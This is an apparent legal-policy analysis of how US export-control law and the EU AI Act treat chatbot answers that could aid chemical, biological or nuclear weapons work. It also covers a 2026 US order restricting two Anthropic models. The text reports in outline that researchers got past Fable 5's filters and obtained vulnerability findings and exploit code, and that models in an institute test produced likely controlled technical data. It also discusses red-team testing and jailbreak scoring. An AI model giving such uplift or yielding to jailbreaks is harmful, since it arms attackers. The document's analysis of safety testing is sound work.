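The user's purpose usually makes no difference. Under a note in the regulations, reproduced in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, an item's intended use after export is not by itself a factor in deciding whether the ITAR apply. A model's answer would therefore contain the same technical data whether it went to a student writing an essay or a man planning a poisoning.

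A written exchange with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, is enough to export technical data. A company also needs approval to provide a "defence service", which includes helping or training a foreign person to design, produce or use a defence article. A chatbot's help to a beginner fits this definition rather well, since much of it is coaching. But it is unclear from the definition whether a company provides a service when its software answers automatically, or whether coaching that uses only public facts counts.

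### Which weapons the Munitions List covers

Information usually counts as technical data only if it relates to something on the US Munitions List. Category XIV of the list (eCFR) covers toxicological agents, including nerve agents such as sarin and VX, blister agents such as sulphur mustard, their key ingredients, and any other chemical warfare agent "adapted for use in war". It expressly excludes chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, common industrial chemicals that armies used as weapons in the First World War. Advice about some of the crudest chemical weapons may therefore not be technical data.

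Category XIV covers 12 kinds of microbe, including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, if someone has genetically modified them to survive longer in the open or to defeat detection, immunity or treatment. It also covers agents from the Commerce Control List that someone has processed to spread or persist better. It doesn't cover pathogens in their natural form, and unpublished information about producing them is usually "technology" under the EAR. A non-expert trying to grow a natural pathogen would mostly ask about matters the EAR cover, and the ITAR would apply only to questions about turning it into a weapon.

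Category XIV also lists modelling and simulation tools for designing chemical or biological weapons, but only those developed with Defense Department funding, so the entry does not cover an ordinary commercial chatbot.

Category XVI, on nuclear weapons, covers tools that simulate the effects of a nuclear explosion, along with related parts and data. It does not cover bomb designs, which another law governs. Neither category mentions radiological weapons. A home-made dirty bomb is probably not on the list as an explosive device either. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), the State Department confirmed that improvised explosive devices are not on the list as such, although some of their components may be.

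### The separate law on nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls "Restricted Data", which includes information on how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the plutonium or enriched uranium for them. The ITAR do not apply to exports that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already controls. According to Lexaris's text of the rules, nobody may transfer Restricted Data unless the Act authorises it. The Energy Department's separate controls on nuclear technology, known as Part 810, also cover unclassified help to foreign nuclear programmes.

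Information can be Restricted Data even if the government had no part in producing it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the Act covers it from the moment somebody works it out, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government relied on this principle when it sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer said he had used unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication while the case continued. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

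On the same theory, a model that worked out a weapon design from public physics could produce Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act also applies inside the United States, so it could apply to the American novice in Ohio even though nothing crossed a border. But sharing Restricted Data is a crime only if the person who shares it intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe that the data will have that effect. A company that did not know what its model had written would probably not be guilty.

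### The argument that the company is the exporter

Members of the Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group, argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that export law already covers chatbots' answers. The ITAR and the EAR define controlled information by its content and what it is needed for, not by who wrote it. A missile schematic is as useful to an enemy whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* likewise explains that an item's classification depends on the information in it, not the type of file.

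This part of the argument is convincing. It would be strange if a company could avoid the ITAR by having software write its blueprints.

The exporter's identity is less certain. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad, but the ITAR do not define the term. The institute reasons that the foreign user cannot be the exporter, because the user receives the information. It considers the best candidate to be the company that built the model and gave the user access, since that company decides which safeguards to install and which users to admit. The institute limits this conclusion to closed-weight models run by their own developers.

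If the company is the exporter, civil liability is strict, so the government does not have to show that the company intended the export or was careless. According to Just Security, a company would not automatically escape liability just because a user had tricked its model with a jailbreak. ITAR civil penalties can exceed $1 million per violation, though officials can choose whether to seek them.

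Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a Tennessee professor who had shared military drone research with Chinese and Iranian students. The court held that wilfulness required him to know that his conduct was unlawful, but not that the data was on the Munitions List.

### What the institute's test found

The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of the Munitions List. The testers asked ordinary questions and did not try to get around safeguards. They worked with an expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether products fell under the ITAR. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled technical data in at least one category.

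The institute sensibly withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, so the published result does not show whether any model produced controlled data on chemical or biological weapons. The testers also did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, and the judgement that the ITAR would cover it was an expert opinion, not a DDTC decision.

The test shows that the legal problem exists for at least some weapons, and the institute claims no more than that. It does not measure how often models give such answers or whether an untrained person could use them.

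### When public facts become new controlled data

Much of the information in a chatbot's answers comes from public sources, so many of those answers should be exempt from both the EAR and the ITAR. But the exemptions differ. Information on a public website meets the EAR's test in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The ITAR list eight ways for information to enter the public domain, including newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, but they do not mention the internet.

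In 2016 the State Department expected to propose a new definition of public domain, according to the Commerce Department rule reproduced in vLex's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The ITAR definition still refers to newsstands and second-class mail. A company could argue that a free website counts as a library open to the public, but the text does not settle the point. A procedure posted on an obscure forum might therefore be exempt under the EAR and still controlled under the ITAR.

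Suppose a foreign user asks a model how to make a listed nerve agent. The model could respond in several ways:

- It repeats a passage from a book that any public library holds. The information is in the public domain, and repeating it privately does not change that.
- It takes ten steps from ten published papers and puts them in working order. Every fact is public, but no single source contains the whole procedure.
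- The user describes a failed attempt, and the model works out what went wrong. No published source contains the diagnosis.

The institute argues that a model can create controlled information both by organising scattered facts and by going beyond them. Its argument is stronger for the diagnosis, which is new information in any ordinary sense. The argument is harder to make for the ten-step procedure. American rules on classified documents expressly allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. The ITAR's definition of technical data has no such clause, so a company could reasonably argue that ten public facts are still public when someone puts them in order. The government could reply that the correct order is itself a fact that nobody had published.

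Just Security also argues that an answer to one person is not a publication, because it does not reach the general public. This is true, but it matters only if the information was not already public. Otherwise, reading a published book aloud to a foreign visitor would be an export of technical data.

The tailored answers that help a beginner most are the most likely to fall outside these exemptions, as with the state laws' exclusion for public information.

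### The case against treating answers as exports

Opponents of the institute's argument can say that an AI company supplies a general tool and the user decides what to make with it. If a foreign engineer uses American software to draw a missile fin, the engineer has made the drawing, and it would be odd to call the software company its exporter. BIS reasoned similarly when it advised that renting out computing power ships nothing to the user.

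The comparison works better for experts than for beginners. The engineer already knows how to design the fin and uses the software to draw it. A beginner may supply only a question and get all the technical knowledge from the model. The more uplift a model gives, the less convincing it is to say that the user produced the answer.

The company could also rely on the word "required" in the ITAR's definition of technical data. Models make mistakes, and a wrong answer is not required for making anything. The institute did not check the answers for accuracy, so some of them might not meet the definition. This argument would not help a company whose model was mostly right, since a plan with one bad step may still contain several pieces of technical data.

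An older court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), gives the company more support. Edler had been convicted for helping a French firm with a technique for making missile parts, and the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. To avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, the court read the arms export rules as covering only information significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use.

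*Edler* was a criminal case under an earlier statute, so it does not settle what the government must prove for a civil penalty. But a company could use its reasoning to argue that liability without fault is unconstitutional when the supposed export consists of words. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) also say that the First Amendment may protect model outputs to some degree.

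These arguments would be strongest for a company that had tried to block dangerous answers and missed one, and much weaker for a company that knew its model regularly gave foreigners working procedures for nerve agents and left it running.

### Why a model cannot classify its own answers

To follow the rules exactly, a company would have to know whether the information was controlled and who was about to receive it before its model answered. A chatbot answers in seconds, but export lawyers can spend hours working out whether information is controlled. If they ask DDTC to decide, it aims to give a preliminary response within 10 working days. They can ask it to speed up if it hasn't made a final decision after 45 days.

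Models may get better at classifying what is controlled. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes a small trial in which Claude Opus 4.8 classified items with only a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model sometimes relied on hints in the questions, and IAPS wants tests with real BIS data. Even a perfect classifier could not determine whether an apparently unpublished answer was new to the world or just missing from its records.

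Legal skill does not help a model identify the user. In an example from Just Security, sending information to a Canadian in Canada may require no licence, giving the same information to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Users can hide their location and lie about their nationality. Under the ITAR, the company would also need to know about any citizenship a foreign user had previously held.

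The institute concludes that companies cannot classify answers reliably, cannot risk breaking the law, and cannot block every controlled subject without ruining their products, because the two regimes cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing. Strict limits would also put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese developers, which do not face comparable restrictions.

That argument is persuasive for the control lists as a whole, but less so for chemical and biological weapons. Very few customers have a good reason to ask how to turn anthrax into a weapon, so a company can refuse everyone without finding out where they live. A blanket refusal would also apply to American novices, whom export law does not cover. It would do more harm if it extended to EAR-controlled information on natural pathogens, which vaccine researchers need, and no filter catches every dangerous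 request.

### How the rules can obstruct safety testing

To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a company has to ask it for that help. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that such testing can create an export-control problem even if all the testers are in the United States.

Testers write difficult questions, try to get around the model's safeguards and record any dangerous answers. Their prompts, the answers and the final report can all contain controlled information. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and sharing the material with them can be a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues give several examples:

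- A Canadian researcher at an AI company writes prompts to draw out a procedure for making ricin, a poison. The EAR may apply.
- An American contractor sends a British employee of an AI company test materials that reveal how to turn anthrax into a weapon. The ITAR may apply.
- A European academic at an American university studies a report on a model's dangerous capabilities. Either regime may apply.

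Initial authorisation can take a month or more, but AI companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. Companies can delay the model, keep foreign experts off the team or risk breaking the law. They might also test less.

The EAR are easier to work with than the ITAR. Some biological technology can go to nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence, which may be enough for a team drawn mainly from Western allies. Another exception covers certain work with foreign governments on biodefence, for their official use. The ITAR require authorisation for virtually every foreign recipient, and their special exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do not cover information on biological agents. Both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, so a company that plans ahead does not have to apply before every test.

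The EAR also bans US persons from supporting weapons work, so an American tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about having assisted in designing a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as assistance, and the rule's purpose supports their view, but they want BIS to confirm it.

They do not identify a test that a company cancelled or weakened because of these rules. Their best evidence that the problem is real is an October 2025 submission to the White House, in which OpenAI called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for a general authorisation to test for CBRN risks without individual licences. Companies have an interest in lighter regulation, but this request was for permission to look for dangers in OpenAI's own product.

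Export law may also encourage testing. If a company could be liable for releasing a model that gives controlled information to foreigners, it has a reason to find out beforehand whether the model does so. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while making the tests easier to run. They propose two changes:

- BIS and DDTC should issue guidance that explains which licences testers need, sets deadlines for deciding their applications and confirms that genuine testing does not break the rule on US persons.
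- Both agencies should create a narrow exemption for approved organisations. It might cover only foreign experts from low-risk countries, and require staff screening, record-keeping and audits.

They would extend the same approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. The nuclear tests would probably also require the Energy Department's involvement, because neither BIS nor DDTC can waive the Atomic Energy Act's limits on Restricted Data.

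A related problem is that foreign employees of AI companies may use unreleased models that do not yet have all their safeguards. The institute recommends the "technology control plans" that universities and defence contractors already use. These combine staff screening, training and secure systems, and for AI they would also include logs of how employees use the models. Such a plan would help a company notice when it needed a licence, but would not replace one.

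### What the agencies have said

Neither DDTC nor BIS appears to have published guidance on how its rules apply to a model's answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic placed controls on two families of models and on access to them. Whether a particular answer is technical data is a separate question.

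The State Department revised the Munitions List in a rule that took effect on 15 September 2025. The changes it summarised in the Federal Register concern items such as lead-free birdshot, anti-jamming antennas and underwater vehicles, not AI. The current texts of Categories XIV and XVI do not mention AI either, and no other ITAR amendment from 2025 or 2026 seems to address model outputs.

The Law Reform Institute wants the agencies to concentrate on the most dangerous subjects and accept that no filter is perfect. It also wants them to consider whether foreign models give the same answers. Until the agencies act, a developer can ask DDTC in writing how it interprets the ITAR, but the reply would not authorise any export.

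## Can export law control access to a model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control who could use a model, regardless of what they asked it. It told Anthropic that no foreign person could have access to two of its models without a licence. Officials were reportedly worried about cyber attacks, not CBRN weapons, and they withdrew the requirement after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. The requirement's legal basis was doubtful, mainly because BIS had advised for years that using software on someone else's server is not an export. An order about chemical or biological weapons would have a better legal basis, but it would still not apply to American amateurs.

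### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Commerce acted, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offered AI companies cooperation instead of regulation. The opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers.

Under the order, developers may show the government an advanced model before release, and officials may take up to 30 days to review it. The review mainly covers cyber capabilities but can include other national-security concerns. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly creates no mandatory licence, clearance or permit. By late June the government had not published the procedures or said which "covered frontier models" it wanted to see.

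*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been close to signing a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it. Anthropic had helped officials develop the approach and gave them early access to its next models.

### The three letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had automated filters that blocked requests for potentially harmful cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme could use it.

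Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on to officials.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given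 it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, and HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard carried its report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to a "foreign person" anywhere. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

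Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

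*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that on 18 June, House members from both parties asked the administration whether other companies should expect similar treatment. According to IAPP, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense only if the department had decided to rely on choosing the users instead of on the model's filters.

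On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his letter, which records that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models; and
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

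Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### Was the danger specific to these models?

Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily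 strong.

The government had apparently decided not to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. A commentary from the Cato Institute argues that if such restrictions are lawful and necessary, the administration should apply them to many more models. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss when the reasons for an order are secret.

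### The legal theory

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

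Section 4817 gives the government a reasonable starting point, because it expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by informing a person that a licence is required. However, the power covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. That process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would work. BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but it described the field in very general terms. Commerce does not appear to have held such a public process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which had been out for three days.

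The military-intelligence rule has a different weakness, which is that it concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every foreign person in the world. A programmer in Toronto, for example, has no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence. A Russian agency could easily open an account through Canada, but if the government relied on that argument, it could justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service.

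Both provisions also require an item and a transfer of that item, and it is difficult to find both when someone uses a model through the internet. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers whom the company might need to fix the problem.
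- **Dangerous outputs.** Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers some of these. It would not cover a Canadian lawyer's draft contract, however, so a ban on all foreign use would have to be a precaution against filters that do not work.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to describe as an export.

Mayer Brown raises a related problem with treating the model itself as technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something, and the EAR's definition uses "required" instead. The letter did not identify what these models were required for. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

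### The advisory opinions on cloud software

BIS said in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, and according to Mayer Brown they were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

An advisory opinion is an agency's interpretation of its rules, so BIS can revise it. The government could also argue that a chatbot differs from the software BIS had been considering. Someone who uses an online spreadsheet gets back a calculation based on their own figures, while someone who uses a chatbot may learn how to do something new. This difference is a good reason to treat certain answers as exports of technology, but a weaker reason to require a licence for every use of the model, including uses that transfer nothing sensitive.

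In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

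Even if the bill passed, Commerce would have to show that a particular model was an item it could control. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items BIS wants to control but hasn't yet written a permanent entry for. BIS would have to publish technical criteria, so every developer would know which models were covered. That would be fairer than a private letter, but BIS would need criteria it could defend in public.

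### Legion's lawsuit

*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* could have tested the theory. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, built its product with Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June.

Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to OpenAI or any other company (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on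 Anthropic's advanced models*).

The case would have been difficult to win. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute usually used to challenge federal agencies. So challengers generally have to show that officials acted outside their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they explained a decision badly. Legion's strongest argument was therefore that access is not an export, because a court that agreed would have had to conclude that Commerce had no authority to act.

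No court ruled on that question. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order, according to Sawicki (2026) in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government can therefore use the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling against that theory to cite.

### Would a CBRN finding support the same kind of order?

If tests showed that a new model greatly increased untrained people's chances of making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards were easy to bypass, Commerce would have better authority to act than it had in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce privately tell companies that they need a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used this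 power fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

Section 744.4 of the EAR, the catch-all rule on chemical and biological weapons, would also suit a worldwide order better than the military-intelligence rule did, because it already applies to every country. But Commerce has normally used such letters against named buyers, and a test showing that a model could help novices would not identify any user who intended to build a weapon. The government would have to argue that the chance of at least one such person among millions of foreign users was an unacceptable risk. The rule does not clearly exclude that argument, but officials wrote it for particular exports.

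If Commerce relied only on section 744.4, it would again have to explain why access is an export. It could avoid this by using section 744.6, which covers "support" by US persons and does not require an export. Under that section, BIS can tell a US person that an activity needs a licence because it could involve support for a weapons programme. Providing a chatbot is a service, so this is probably the best legal basis for a CBRN order. But a lone amateur may not count as a weapons programme, and the rule does not name radiological weapons.

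(Section 744.6 also covers support for military intelligence, so Commerce could have tried this route in June. Mayer Brown does not list it among the grounds in the letter.)

An order would also need convincing evidence. The Amazon researchers' report showed officials a particular weakness, but the dispute soon turned to whether weaker models could do the same things. The same dispute would arise over biology and take longer to settle, because a laboratory trial with novices takes weeks, while Anthropic could run the cyber demonstration on other models within days. Officials who had to act quickly would probably rely on written tests, which have so far shown much larger effects than the laboratory trial.

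The greatest limitation is that an order based on nationality does not apply to Americans. The June order kept American amateurs away from Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need nationality controls too. If those controls work, the next order could cut off a vaccine researcher in Oxford and leave the man in Ohio with full access.

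Such orders could also push users towards models without effective safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the June order showed allied countries that they could lose access without warning. Among other measures, they recommend open-weight models as a hedge. This is sensible for a hospital or a bank that needs uninterrupted access, but more demand for capable open models could make it easier for an amateur to find one that no company supervises.

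### What "voluntary" has meant since June

In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limit without issuing any public export order. OpenAI called it a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

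*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the Anthropic letter amounted to the mandatory clearance that the executive order had disclaimed. The comparison is slightly off, because clearance comes before a release and this letter came after one. But R Street is right about the effect on other companies. HSF Kramer similarly argues that a developer takes a serious risk by staying out of a voluntary review when the government may respond with export controls.

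Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but this did not prevent the order, which came three days after it. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may still resolve such disputes faster than a lawsuit, and the resolution of this one in 18 days supports that view. In return, Anthropic made commitments about future models that no statute required.

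Anthropic has promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help with the testing. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks, so that companies and officials can agree on which ones are serious. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what a person could do with other tools;
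- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn the result into an attack; and
- how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The companies are writing these criteria for cyber attacks, but they would also be useful for CBRN risks. The first criterion is close to uplift. The last two criteria matter especially for non-experts, who could copy a simple technique from a website but could not develop a difficult one. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards also protect against misuse outside cybersecurity, so officials could face a similar decision about a jailbreak in another field.

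These arrangements depend on agreement between a few companies and the administration in office. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for deciding when the government may block a model. Just Security observes that without such rules, Commerce may have little choice but to send private letters to one company at a time.

### The November rule on rented chips

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also concerns remote access, but to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to stop companies from avoiding restrictions on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country. BIS describes the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule also deleted the control-list entry for model weights.

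The new section 744.24 requires a licence for advanced chips or related items when someone knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies based in Macau, China or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's computing between linked sites (National Law Review, 2026). It also covers computing rented through an intermediary.

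Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that before shipping. Data centres that were already renting out this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. A narrow exclusion covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

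The rule gives BIS a firmer way to control remote access than the June letter did, because it applies to an identifiable item, the chips in the data centre. BIS treats a change in their use as a transfer. Some doubt about its authority remains, but BIS does not have to call each customer's use of a model an export. For the same reason, the rule does not cover someone who uses a finished model without renting a data centre, such as a student in Beijing who asks an American chatbot a question.

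Some models that might matter for biology could also be trained without exceeding the threshold. Processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Chips at the limit can therefore do about 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, but only about four days to reach 10^23, the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models. A Chinese company could rent that much computing without needing a licence under section 744.24, although the older catch-all rules would still apply if the supplier knew that the model was for a weapons programme.

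## What does the EU AI Act require of a model that could help someone build a weapon?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess whether their models could help someone build a CBRN weapon, to reduce that risk, and to protect the models from theft. These duties cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. The Act does not define how much help is too much. Developers propose their own limits, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to challenge those limits.

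### The recital on weapons

The Act begins with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law. Recital 110 lists "systemic risks" that general-purpose models could pose. They include CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. The wording is close to that of the 2023 American executive order but omits the word "non-experts". The recital covers amateurs, who face the highest barriers, as well as trained chemists who have never worked with nerve agents.

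A recital guides how courts and officials interpret a law but imposes no duty. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force. So the Commission cannot fine a company for breaching Recital 110 unless the company also breached one of the Act's articles.

Recital 110 still matters because the articles never mention weapons. They define systemic risk by large effects on things like public health, safety and public security. The recital would count against a company that argued this definition excludes help with weapons. In a July 2025 press release quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, the Commission also gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of systemic risk.

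### Which models have systemic risk

The EU AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 51, such a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it because it considers the model equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws.

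The definition compares a model with its rivals, but the danger from an amateur depends on what the model can do. Suppose a model released in 2026 can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. By 2029 it may be far behind the most advanced models, but it will help the beginner just as much. The compute threshold partly solves this problem, because the amount of compute used to train a model does not fall as other models improve. However, the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

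Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. For a planned training run, the notice could be due before training begins. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply.

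The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then considers the criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII*, reproduced by Prighter, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, capability tests and the number of users. None of the criteria mentions weapons, so evidence that a model helps novices build them would have to be considered as a test of its capabilities. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

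### The four duties in Article 55

Once a model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing the model as well as from its use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, without undue delay; and
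- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber attacks.

The duty to mitigate in Article 55 goes further than the American state laws, which mainly require developers to keep the promises in their own frameworks. A company that did nothing about a serious CBRN risk would breach the article even if it had never promised to act. But the article does not define how much mitigation is enough.

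The duty to report serious incidents has a gap similar to California's. The Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred, such as death, serious injury or major damage to property, so a developer may not have to report an attack that police stop in time. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not resolve this question.

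### Why open weights do not escape

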